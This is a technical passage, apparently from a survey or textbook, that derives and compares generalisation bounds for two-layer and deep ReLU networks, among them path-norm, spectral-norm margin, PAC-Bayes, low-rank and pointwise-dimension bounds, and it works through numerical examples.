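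The *contraction lemma* bounds the Rademacher complexity of the losses using that of the network's outputs. If changing the output by some amount changes the loss by at most $G$ times that amount, then $\hat{\mathfrak R}(\ell\circ F)\le G\,\hat{\mathfrak R}(F)$. For labels $\pm1$, Lei and Xie use a loss with $G=1$. It is 1 when the output has the wrong sign and falls linearly to 0 as $yf(x)$ increases from 0 to 1. This loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the error rate.

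### Deriving the path-norm bound

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, introduced a bound in terms of the *path norm*. For a two-layer network it is

$$\sum_{j=1}^N|a_j|\,\|w_j\|,$$

the size of each neuron's output weight times the length of its input-weight vector, summed over neurons. Let $F$ be the class of two-layer ReLU networks with path norm at most $B$. We can leave out the constants $b_j$, since an extra input that always equals 1 does the same job.

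The derivation begins by rescaling each neuron. For any $c\ge0$, the ReLU satisfies $\sigma(ct)=c\,\sigma(t)$. Writing $w_j=\|w_j\|\,u_j$ with $u_j$ of length 1 gives

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\|w_j\|\,\sigma(\langle u_j,x\rangle).$$

Now multiply by the random signs, sum over the examples, and pull out the path norm:

$$\sum_i s_if(x_i)=\sum_j a_j\|w_j\|\sum_i s_i\,\sigma(\langle u_j,x_i\rangle)\;\le\;B\,\sup_{\|u\|\le1}\Big|\sum_i s_i\,\sigma(\langle u,x_i\rangle)\Big|.$$

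What remains concerns a single neuron. Removing the absolute value costs at most a factor of 2, because the signs are symmetric and $u=0$ always achieves zero. The ReLU's slope is at most 1, so the contraction lemma lets us drop it, which leaves a linear function:

$$\mathbb E_s\sup_{\|u\|\le1}\sum_i s_i\langle u,x_i\rangle=\mathbb E_s\Big\|\sum_i s_ix_i\Big\|\le\Big(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

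The equality holds because the best $u$ points in the direction of $\sum_i s_ix_i$. The inequality holds because the cross terms $s_is_k\langle x_i,x_k\rangle$ average to zero. Putting the steps together,

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(F)\le\frac{2B}{n}\Big(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For inputs of length 1 and a loss with $G=1$, the resulting generalisation bound is

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\frac{4B}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

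The proof requires a $B$ chosen before seeing the data, but we only know a network's path norm after training. The standard remedy is to apply the bound for every whole number $B=1,2,3,\dots$ with failure probability $\delta/(B(B+1))$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, and we can use the one for the measured path norm rounded up to the next whole number. The smaller failure probability adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound.

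With Lei and Xie's 13,007 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.036 and $4B/\sqrt n$ is about $0.035B$. Even with zero training loss and $B$ fixed in advance, the bound is below 1 only if the path norm is at most about 27.

### Width and the path norm

The width $N$ does not appear in the bound. Dividing a network's output by $B$ gives a weighted average of single neurons with input weights of length 1, some with their signs flipped. (If the path norm is less than $B$, the average also includes the zero function.) An average can't match the random signs better than its best member. Adding neurons puts more terms into the average but doesn't enlarge the set of functions they are chosen from. For example, replacing each neuron with two copies, each with half the output weight, doubles the width but changes neither the function nor the path norm.

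A class of networks that can fit every labelling of the training inputs must also allow large path norms. Suppose networks with path norm at most $B$ can fit every labelling with $yf(x)\ge1$ on every example. Then for any signs $s_i=\pm1$ some network has $\frac1n\sum_i s_if(x_i)\ge1$, so the Rademacher complexity is at least 1. For inputs of length 1, the complexity is at most $2B/\sqrt n$, so $B\ge\sqrt n/2$. With 13,007 examples, $B$ must be at least 57. Since $4B/\sqrt n$ is then at least 2, the generalisation bound is necessarily vacuous for such a class.

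Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, gave a bound in terms of the product $\|W\|_F\,\|a\|$, where $\|W\|_F$, the *Frobenius norm*, is the square root of the sum of the squared input weights, and $\|a\|$ is the length of the vector of output weights. Their main advance concerned deep networks, where earlier bounds grew exponentially with depth. For two layers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the product is never smaller than the path norm, and it can be much larger. For example, if a network has two neurons with $|a_j|=\|w_j\|=1$, the path norm and the product are both 2. Multiplying the first neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function and the path norm unchanged, but increases the product to about 10.1.

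In practice, the path norm usually grows with width. *Kaiming initialisation*, a common way to choose starting weights, usually draws each weight from a Gaussian with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. Then $\|w_j\|$ is about $\sqrt2$ and $|a_j|$ averages about $1.13/\sqrt N$, so the path norm before training is about $1.6\sqrt N$. It passes 27 at fewer than 300 neurons and is over 800 at $2^{18}$ neurons. If training leaves the weights of a network that wide near their initial values, the bound is vacuous however well the network performs.

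### Distance from the initial weights

Gradient descent often moves the weights of a wide network only a short way, so most of their size comes from the random start. Random starting weights are independent of the training labels, so it seems wrong to count them as something training selected. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, therefore measured the input weights from their initial values $W^0$. For one output and inputs of length 1, Lei and Xie give the order of their bound as

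$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\|W^0\|\,\|a\|+\|W-W^0\|_F\,\|a\|+\sqrt N\Big),$$

up to logarithms, where $\|W^0\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W^0$ can stretch a vector.

The distance $\|W-W^0\|_F$ can be far smaller than $\|W\|_F$, but the bound still depends on width through the term $\sqrt N$. With $2^{18}$ neurons and 13,007 examples, $\sqrt{N/n}$ alone is about 4.5. E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, report that the best bound that Neyshabur's team calculated for real two-layer networks was still of order $10^5$.

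Lei and Xie combine distance from initialisation with the path norm. Their measure is

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^N|a_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\|,$$

which is zero if no input weights move. The output weights still count at full size, because for them the distance from initialisation and the size itself are usually close.

Consider the class of networks with $\|a\|\le\alpha$ and $\|W-W^0\|_F\le\beta$, and let $\kappa_{\max}$ be the largest $\kappa$ in it. For any activation function with slope at most 1, Lei and Xie prove that the Rademacher complexity is at most

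$$\underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{n}\Big(\sum_{j,i}\sigma(\langle w_j^0,x_i\rangle)^2\Big)^{1/2}}_{\text{initial features}}+\underbrace{\frac{\kappa_{\max}}{n}\Big[(2+\sqrt5)\Big(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}+c_N\Big\|\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\Big\|^{1/2}\Big]}_{\text{movement}},$$

where $c_N$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln N}$ and the last norm is a spectral norm. The initial-features term is what one would pay for training only the output weights on top of the random neurons.

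The rescaling step from the ordinary path-norm proof fails here because a neuron's movement contributes $\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle)-\sigma(\langle w_j^0,x\rangle)$, which need not double when $w_j-w_j^0$ doubles. Lei and Xie instead split the neurons according to whether they moved more than a small distance $r$. By a variance inequality, the neurons that moved less add a term proportional to $r\alpha\sqrt N$ to the bound. They choose $r=\kappa_{\max}/(\alpha\sqrt N)$ so that the width cancels.

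For neurons that moved further, they divide each difference by the distance moved, which factors out $\kappa$. They then sort the distances into shells, from $r$ to $2r$, from $2r$ to $4r$, and so on. Within a shell the distance varies by at most a factor of 2, so dividing by it loosens the bound by at most that factor, and the single-neuron argument applies. There is one class of functions for each neuron and shell, and taking the maximum over all of them adds only a term with the square root of the logarithm of their number, which is where $\ln N$ comes from.

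How much $\kappa$ improves on $\|W-W^0\|_F\|a\|$ depends on which neurons move. When all output weights equal $1/\sqrt N$, $\kappa$ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt N$ if only one neuron moves, and the two quantities are equal if every neuron moves the same distance.

### A nearly matching lower bound

Lei and Xie also prove that the complexity of this class can't be much smaller than their upper bound. For ReLU networks with one output, it is at least

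$$\frac{(\beta-r_0)\,\alpha}{4\sqrt2\,n}\Big(\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\alpha}{2\sqrt2\,n}\Big(\sum_{j,i}\sigma(\langle w_j^0,x_i\rangle)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $r_0$ is the length of the shortest initial weight vector and $\beta\ge r_0$. The proof puts all the output weight on the neuron with that shortest vector and lets only that neuron move. Since $t=\sigma(t)-\sigma(-t)$, a single ReLU neuron can match random signs at least half as well as a linear function can. Because $\kappa_{\max}=\alpha\beta$ for this class, the upper and lower bounds have the same form when $\beta$ is well above $r_0$. The paper's abstract describes them as matching up to a constant, but the theorems leave a logarithmic factor in the width.

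The lower bound applies to the complexity of the whole class, and gradient descent may return a network with a far smaller generalisation gap. A better bound for that network would have to use some property of it other than the sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

It also shows that the initial-features term is unavoidable for this class. This term can grow with width. Lei and Xie argue that it does not increase with $N$ under Kaiming initialisation, which is true for a fixed $\alpha$ if the input weights have variance $2/N$. But with variance $2/d$, the default in the PyTorch software they used, the squared outputs of the initial neurons sum to about $N/d$ for an input of length 1, so the term grows as $\sqrt{N/d}$. With 1,024 inputs, 13,007 examples and output weights that keep their initial overall size of about $\sqrt2$, the term contributes about 0.006 to the generalisation bound at 64 neurons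 and about 0.4 at $2^{18}$. The logarithmic dependence on width therefore applies only to the movement term.

### Tests on pairs of image classes

Lei and Xie trained two-layer ReLU networks to distinguish images of handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, using 6,742 ones and 6,265 sevens. They also trained networks to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR10, using 5,000 images of each. Every input was a vector of length 1 with 1,024 entries. Widths ranged from $2^6$ to $2^{18}$ neurons on MNIST and from $2^6$ to $2^{17}$ on CIFAR10, with five random seeds. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR10.

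On MNIST, the path norm measured from the initial weights was much smaller than the corresponding quantities in earlier bounds, and it grew less with width. Lei and Xie also calculated several bounds in full, including all constants, and report that only theirs stayed below 1 in every setting. The largest MNIST network has more than 20,000 weights per training example, so this is a big improvement on bounds that use the parameter count or the ordinary path norm. The evidence for CIFAR10 is less clear, because the caption of the plot comparing the full bounds names the data sets as MNIST and ijcnn1, not CIFAR10.

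A bound below 1 is a weak standard for these tasks, because guessing gives an error rate of about 50% and the bound limits only the gap between training and test error. Its constants also keep it from getting very small. It rounds $\kappa$ up to at least 1, so with 13,007 examples and 95% confidence it allows a gap of at least 12 percentage points, even for a network whose weights have barely moved from initialisation. Testing on 10,000 held-out examples gives a margin of about 1.2 points at the same confidence.

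The tasks are also easy, because a 1 and a 7 differ in only a few strokes and a network can learn to separate them without moving far from its initial weights. Early stopping limits the movement further. The experiments therefore don't show whether the bound stays below 1 when a network must learn ten or a thousand classes, or when training continues until it fits every label exactly.

### Predicting the test loss from the target function

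All these bounds need the trained network's weights. E and colleagues call such results *a posteriori* and prove an *a priori* estimate, which depends instead on the function the network is trying to learn. It applies to a network chosen by minimising

$$\hat R(f)+\lambda\,(\text{path norm}+1),\qquad \lambda\ge4\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}},$$

where the path norm now uses the sum of the magnitudes of each neuron's input weights instead of their length. The loss is half the squared error.

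The target $f^*$ must be an average of ReLU neurons, possibly infinitely many:

$$f^*(x)=\int a(w)\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\,d\pi(w),$$

where $\pi$ is a probability distribution over input-weight vectors whose magnitudes sum to 1. Many choices of $a$ and $\pi$ may give the same function. The *Barron norm* $\gamma$ is the smallest possible root-mean-square size of $a$ among them. It is small for functions that a few neurons with modest weights can represent. Functions whose Fourier transform decays fast enough also have a finite Barron norm.

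For inputs with entries between $-1$ and 1, targets between 0 and 1, and no noise in the labels, E and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathbb E\,|f(x)-f^*(x)|^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\gamma^2}{N}+\lambda\hat\gamma+\frac{\hat\gamma+\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\gamma=\max\{1,\gamma\}$ and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The term $\gamma^2/N$ is the approximation error, and the rest is estimation error. An older bound for sigmoid networks had an estimation error of order $Nd\ln(n)/n$, which is useless once there are more weights than examples. Here extra width can only help. With at least $\sqrt n$ neurons and the smallest allowed $\lambda$, the whole bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms.

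The proof uses the existence of a good network, which training does not have to find. Some network formed by averaging $N$ neurons drawn at random from $\pi$ approximates $f^*$ with squared error at most $3\gamma^2/N$ and has path norm at most $2\gamma$. The minimiser of the penalised loss has a penalised loss no higher than this network's. This inequality limits the minimiser's path norm, and a Rademacher bound then controls its test loss.

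Kernel methods fit linear models in features whose distribution $\pi$ is fixed in advance, which can make the norm of the target much larger. The estimate also suggests that neural networks should beat kernel methods in such cases. If $f^*$ is a single ReLU neuron, $\gamma=1$, but the norm for features spread evenly over all directions is infinite. E and colleagues fitted this target with both methods and estimated the exponent $\beta$ in a test loss proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. For 10, 100 and 1,000 input dimensions, $\beta$ was 1.18, 1.23 and 1.02 for the network, and 0.50, 0.35 and 0.14 for the kernel method.

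Two conditions limit what this implies for ordinary training. The theorem assumes an exact minimiser of the penalised loss, and no theorem in the paper shows that gradient descent finds one. Nor can it tell us in advance how a network will do on photographs, because nobody knows the Barron norm of the function that labels them. E and colleagues also point out that very wide networks trained from common initialisations may do no better than the corresponding kernel method. (Arora, Du and colleagues proved a test-error bound in 2019 for gradient descent in that regime.)

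### When the rate depends on the input dimension

A bound that uses less of the network's structure can be much weaker. *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (Nguwi and Privault, 2026) also gives bounds computable before training, and these allow unbounded losses. The paper limits the weights' expected size using the initialisation, the step sizes and the number of steps, instead of measuring the trained weights.

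Their argument treats the loss as a function of the whole example $(x,y)$ and uses only a limit on how steeply it can change. The gap is then at most that steepness times the *Wasserstein distance* between the training sample and the true distribution, meaning the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. In high dimensions the Wasserstein distance shrinks slowly, because $n$ points leave most of the space far from any example. The resulting bound on the gap is of order

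$$n^{-1/(d+d_{\text{out}})},$$

where $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs. With 1,024 inputs and one output, halving it would take $2^{1025}$ times as many examples.

Nguwi and Privault call this rate "not sharp" and do not test it numerically. They also prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, which their simulations match, but that result applies to examples independent of the training data, so it describes how accurately a held-out set estimates the test loss. The path-norm proofs achieve $n^{-1/2}$ on the training data itself, for bounded losses, because they only need to control sums of ReLU neurons with limited weights. The Wasserstein argument has to cover every function of the same steepness, including functions that no small-weight network can represent.

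## Bounds for deep networks from norms, margins and rank

The path-norm bound relied on a two-layer network being a weighted sum of single neurons, but deep networks do not have this form. Each layer works on the outputs of the layer before, so a small early error can grow large by the output. Bounds for deep networks therefore tend to contain a product over the layers. Later work has shrunk this product or moved it into a logarithm, but the remaining term, a count of dimensions, is still too large for most real networks.

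### How errors grow with depth

Take a ReLU network without the constants $b_\ell$ and feed it two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. The first weight matrix can increase the distance between them by at most a factor of $\|W_1\|$, its spectral norm. The ReLU never increases distances. Applying this to each layer in turn gives

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le\Pi\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad \Pi=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W_\ell\|.$$

If ten layers each have spectral norm 2, then $\Pi=2^{10}=1{,}024$. If each norm is 1.1, $\Pi$ is about 2.6, and if each is 0.9, the distances shrink. Tsilivis and Zou (2023), in *On the Generalization of Neural Networks*, note that growth with depth depends entirely on the largest stretch in each layer.

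Errors in the weights grow in the same way. In a ten-layer network where each layer has spectral norm 2, an error in the third layer's weights that changes that layer's output by $\varepsilon$ can change the network's output by $2^7\varepsilon=128\varepsilon$. To fix the network's output to a given accuracy, we must therefore specify the early layers much more precisely, so a generalisation bound has to cover more distinguishable networks.

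### The margin loss

A network for several classes has one output per class and chooses the class with the highest score. Its *margin* on an example is the score of the correct class minus the best wrong score,

$$m(x,y)=f(x)_y-\max_{j\ne y}f(x)_j,$$

which is negative when the network is wrong. For a threshold $\gamma>0$, the *margin loss* is 1 if $m<0$, falls linearly from 1 to 0 as $m$ rises from 0 to $\gamma$, and is 0 beyond that. This extends Lei and Xie's two-class loss, which had $\gamma=1$, and its expected value is likewise at least the error rate. Its slope is $1/\gamma$, so the contraction lemma gives smaller bounds for larger $\gamma$. On the other hand, a larger $\gamma$ also increases the training loss, because more examples fall short of the threshold.

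Margins are meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 1,000 multiplies every margin by 1,000 without changing any prediction. Rescaling could therefore make a bound that depended on the weights only through $1/\gamma$ as small as we like, even for a network that had memorised random labels. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives this kind of rescaling as the reason valid margin bounds divide the margin by a measure of the weights' size.

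### The spectral-norm bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use $\Pi$ as the main part of that measure. Before seeing the data, choose a reference matrix $M_\ell$ for each layer, such as zero or the initial weights. Let $c_\ell$ be the distance of layer $\ell$ from its reference, calculated by taking the length of each neuron's row in $W_\ell-M_\ell$ and adding up the lengths. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

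$$P(\text{wrong class})\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{\gamma n}\;\Pi\,\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{c_\ell}{\|W_\ell\|}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, $h$ is the largest width in the network, and $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The factor $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared lengths. For inputs of length 1 it equals $\sqrt n$, so the complexity term falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Width appears explicitly only in a logarithm, and the number of classes does not appear.

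The sum over layers corrects for how widely the weights are spread. If the reference matrices are zero, each ratio $c_\ell/\|W_\ell\|$ is at least 1, so the correction is at least $L^{3/2}$, or about 32 for ten layers. If the ten weight matrices are 512-by-512 and each stretches every direction equally, each ratio is 512 and the correction is about 16,000.

A large $\Pi$ does not necessarily make the bound large, because a network that stretches its inputs by 1,024 can also have margins 1,024 times larger. But real inputs rarely line up with the direction of greatest stretch in every layer, so margins grow much less than $\Pi$. In the 512-neuron example, even perfect alignment would not reduce the bound enough. For inputs of length 1, no margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,\Pi$, so with 50,000 examples the complexity term is at least $16{,}191/(\sqrt2\cdot223.6)\approx51$, before constants and logarithms,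 whatever the spectral norms.

### Covering one layer at a time

The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list, called a *cover*, such that every network's outputs on the training inputs are close to those of some network on the list. The bound then depends on the logarithm of the list's length, much as the finite-class bound depends on $\ln|H|$.

Bartlett and colleagues build the list layer by layer. Suppose the data arriving at layer $\ell$ have total size $B_\ell$, measured like $\|X\|_F$. Every allowed weight matrix can be approximated to within $\varepsilon_\ell$ on these data by averaging a few matrices from a fixed collection, and the number of such averages $K_\ell$ satisfies

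$$\ln K_\ell\lesssim\frac{c_\ell^2B_\ell^2}{\varepsilon_\ell^2}\ln(2h^2).$$

The earlier layers can stretch the inputs, so $B_\ell\le\|X\|_F\prod_{j<\ell}\|W_j\|$. The later layers can stretch the approximation error, so it contributes up to $e_\ell=\varepsilon_\ell\prod_{j>\ell}\|W_j\|$ to the error at the output. Written in terms of $e_\ell$, the spectral norms of all the other layers combine:

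$$\ln K_\ell\lesssim\frac{1}{e_\ell^2}\Big(\|X\|_F\,\Pi\,\frac{c_\ell}{\|W_\ell\|}\Big)^2\ln(2h^2).$$

The full list contains every combination of choices, so the log of its length is the sum of these terms. We then divide a total output error $\varepsilon$ among the layers to minimise this sum. The minimum occurs when $e_\ell$ is proportional to $(c_\ell/\|W_\ell\|)^{2/3}$, which leads to the unusual exponents in the theorem. A standard argument then combines covers at many values of $\varepsilon$ into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

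### What the bound tracks in trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues use the bound to compare networks, not as a numerical guarantee. They trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR10 with plain stochastic gradient descent, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms rose and fell with the gap between training and test error, and was higher for random labels. The product also kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

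The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after division by the complexity measure, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. Normalised margins were much larger on MNIST, an easy data set, than on CIFAR10. On CIFAR100 they were about as small as on CIFAR10 with random labels, in line with the network's high test error on CIFAR100. Weight decay made no visible difference to the normalised margins. The measure therefore changes when the labels are scrambled, as a useful bound requires, but this evidence is only correlational and does not give an error bound below 100%.

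### Noise in the weights, and products of Frobenius norms

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro obtained a similar bound at about the same time by adding random noise to the weights. As Tsilivis and Zou explain, the noise must, with probability at least one half, change no output by more than $\gamma/4$. A PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error of randomly drawn networks, then gives a bound for the original network. Its complexity term depends on how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from one fixed in advance. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\nu$ centred on a weight vector $w$, and the same noise centred on zero, this distance is $\|w\|^2/(2\nu^2)$. A larger $\nu$ therefore gives a tighter bound, as long as the noise still meets the $\gamma/4$ condition.

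If every layer has spectral norm $s$ and width $h$, noise in one layer can shift the output by about $\nu\sqrt h\,s^{L-1}$ for inputs of length 1. To keep the total shift from $L$ layers near $\gamma$, we need $\nu\approx\gamma/(L\sqrt h\,s^{L-1})$. Substituting this gives the form of their result,

$$\frac{L\sqrt h\;\Pi}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_\ell\|_F^2}{\|W_\ell\|^2}\Big)^{1/2},$$

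up to logarithms. With zero references, the complexity term of Bartlett and colleagues is never larger than this, constants and logarithms aside, and it can be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt h$ when a few neurons hold most of the weight. The noise argument has the simpler proof.

The 2015 bound of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had the form $2^L\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, because their proof removed the layers one at a time and each removal multiplied the bound by 2. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir carried out the same steps inside a logarithm, which reduced $2^L$ to a factor of order $\sqrt L$. For very deep networks, they also proved a bound with no explicit dependence on depth, but it falls only as $n^{-1/4}$.

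The product of Frobenius norms still depends heavily on depth. A matrix's *singular values* are the factors by which it stretches along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, and the number of nonzero singular values is the *rank*. If a matrix has rank $r$ and its nonzero singular values all equal 1, its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt r$. For ten such layers of rank 50, the product of the spectral norms is 1, but the product of the Frobenius norms is $50^5$, or about 310 million.

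### Li and colleagues: the Jacobian and a count of weights

*On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2018) replaces the worst-case product $\Pi$ with the stretching that occurs at the training inputs. For a given input $x$, some neurons are on and the others output zero, so the network acts on $x$ as a single matrix $J_x$, called the Jacobian, with $f(x)=J_x\,x$. The spectral norm of $J_x$ is at most $\Pi$ and usually far smaller, because the layers' directions of greatest stretch do not line up.

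The theorem concerns a class of $L$-layer ReLU networks of width $h$ whose weight matrices have rank at most $r$. Every network in the class must satisfy $\|J_x\|\le J$ at every training input, with similar limits for each block of consecutive layers. If the inputs have length at most $\rho$, the Rademacher complexity of the margin loss over this class is of order

$$\frac{\rho J}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,h\,r\,\ln C}{n}},$$

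where $C$ combines the Jacobian limits with $n$, the depth, the margin and the spectral norms. The margin loss never exceeds 1, and Li and colleagues use this to replace $\rho J/\gamma$ with $\min\{\rho J/\gamma,\,1\}$. When the Jacobian is large compared with the margin, the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,h\,r\,\ln C}{n}}.$$

This version is close to a count of parameters, because a rank-$r$ matrix of size $h\times h$ is the product of an $h\times r$ and an $r\times h$ matrix and so takes about $2hr$ numbers to describe. The bound has attracted interest for use in guarantees for pruned networks because it does not depend on how the network was trained or pruned, and it gets smaller as the width falls. For ten layers of width 512 and 50,000 examples, it is below 1 only if $r$ is less than about 10, even with $\ln C$ and all constants set to 1.

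The limit $J$ applies to every network in the class, so we can't replace it with the Jacobian measured in one trained network. Li and colleagues treat the factor $\ln C$ as nearly constant because measured Jacobians grow slowly with depth. But if we know only the spectral norms, $C$ can grow like their product, so $\ln C$ can grow in proportion to $L$ and add a factor of $\sqrt L$ to the bound.

Li and colleagues compared the bounds on a simplified VGG19, a deep image classifier, trained on CIFAR10, leaving out the factor $\rho/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ common to all of them. Their complexity measure was between $10^4$ and $10^5$, even with the spectral product in place of the Jacobian, which was about 100 times smaller. The measures of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro were between $10^8$ and $10^9$, and that of Golowich and colleagues was between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$.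 Li and colleagues describe all these figures as estimates, because the theorems require limits over whole classes that nobody can compute. With CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, restoring the common factor turns even a measure of $10^4$ into about 45 times $\rho/\gamma$, the ratio of input size to margin.

### Low-rank weights

The factor $r$ would make the bound much tighter if trained networks had low-rank weights, and there is some reason to expect they do. In a deep network without nonlinearities, penalising the squared weights of $L$ layers is equivalent to penalising $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the layers' product. As $L$ grows, $\sigma_i^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every nonzero $\sigma_i$, so the penalty approaches the rank.

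Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, prove a bound that uses such sums for each layer, with an exponent $p_\ell$ between 0 and 2. Write $\|W\|_{(p)}^p=\sum_i\sigma_i(W)^p$ and let $h_\ell$ be the width of layer $\ell$. For inputs of length at most $\rho$ and zero reference matrices, the main term is

$$\Big(\frac L\gamma\Big)^{\frac{p}{p+2}}\sqrt{\frac Ln}\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(\rho\,\Pi)^{\frac{2p_\ell}{p_\ell+2}}\Big(\frac{\|W_\ell\|_{(p_\ell)}^{p_\ell}}{\|W_\ell\|^{p_\ell}}\Big)^{\frac{2}{p_\ell+2}}(h_\ell+h_{\ell-1})^{1+\frac{p_\ell}{p_\ell+2}}\right]^{1/2},$$

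where $p$ is the largest of the $p_\ell$. The bound holds for all choices of $p_\ell$ at once, so we can choose the best ones after training.

The proof splits each weight matrix's singular values at a threshold. Only a few can lie above it, so they form a low-rank matrix, whose contribution to the bound is controlled by counting parameters. The rest form a matrix with a small Frobenius norm, whose contribution is controlled by a norm-based argument. The choice of threshold balances the two contributions.

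When every $p_\ell$ is 0, the spectral product and the margin both have exponent zero and survive only in logarithms. The main term becomes the parameter-counting limit

$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(h_\ell+h_{\ell-1})\,\mathrm{rank}(W_\ell)}.$$

For equal widths, the bound is of order $\sqrt{L^2hr/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{L^2h^2/n}$ for a bound based on the total number of weights. Ledent and colleagues note that the earlier result of Li and colleagues matches theirs, up to logarithms, when every spectral norm is 1.

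The table compares the bounds for ten layers of width 512 and rank 50, with 50,000 inputs of length 1 and $\gamma=1$. All nonzero singular values are 1. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | $2^Lr^{L/2}/\sqrt n$ | $1.4\times10^9$ |
| Golowich and colleagues | $r^{L/2}\sqrt{L/n}$ | $4.4\times10^6$ |
| Counting every weight | $\sqrt{L^2h^2/n}$ | 22.9 |
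| Bartlett and colleagues; Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro | $\sqrt{L^3hr/n}$ | 22.6 |
| Ledent and colleagues, all $p_\ell=0$ | $\sqrt{2L^2hr/n}$ | 10.1 |
| Li and colleagues, $\ln C$ taken as 1 | $\sqrt{Lhr/n}$ | 2.3 |

All of these are vacuous, although a spectral product of 1 is the favourable case for norm-based bounds.

In a second theorem, Ledent and colleagues replace the term for stretching by earlier layers with the largest activation observed on the training data. They tested both versions on MNIST networks with three nonlinear hidden layers of 300 to 700 neurons. To encourage low rank, they put four linear layers before each nonlinear one and used the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 90% or more. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR10, holding every spectral norm at 1. As width increased, their bounds grew more slowly than the other bounds compared,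 while the actual generalisation gap stayed roughly constant on MNIST.

This comparison also leaves out constants and logarithms, and Ledent and colleagues state that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless they are aggressively optimised. Even the small MNIST networks get no useful guarantee. The widest has four weight matrices once its linear layers are merged, and if each had rank 10, the parameter-counting limit would still be about 1.8 for 60,000 examples. Another limitation is that most studies find low rank in the *activations*, the outputs of each layer, rather than in the weights.

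### The spectrum of learned features

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the activations directly. They also give each network its own complexity instead of one shared by a whole class. Before seeing the data, fix a probability distribution $\pi$ over networks. The *pointwise dimension* of a network $f$ at resolution $\varepsilon$ is

$$\ln\frac{1}{\pi(\text{networks within }\varepsilon\text{ of }f)},$$

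where the distance between two networks depends on how differently they behave on the data. If $\pi$ is uniform over a finite class and no other member is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$, this is just $\ln|H|$. A network surrounded by many others that behave almost identically has a lower dimension. The gap is then at most of order $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\text{dimension}/n}$, plus a small term for the confidence level.

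For a deep network, let $F_\ell$ be the matrix of layer $\ell$'s outputs on all the training inputs. Ignoring logarithmic terms, Li and Xu bound the pointwise dimension by

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(h_\ell+h_{\ell-1})\,d_\ell,\qquad d_\ell=\frac12\sum_{k:\,\lambda_k\ge\vartheta}\ln\frac{4\lambda_k}{\vartheta},$$

and call the result the *Riemannian dimension*. Here $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $F_{\ell-1}F_{\ell-1}^\top$, scaled up by how much the later layers can stretch, and $\vartheta$ is a threshold that rises with $\varepsilon$. The *effective dimension* $d_\ell$ is thus a smoothed count of the directions that the features use. If the later layers stretch by 1,024, each $\lambda_k$ is multiplied by $1{,}024^2$, but this adds only $\ln1{,}024\approx6.9$ for each direction already above the threshold. Replacing the logarithm by its argument, through $\ln(1+x)\le x$, gives back a spectral-norm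 bound.

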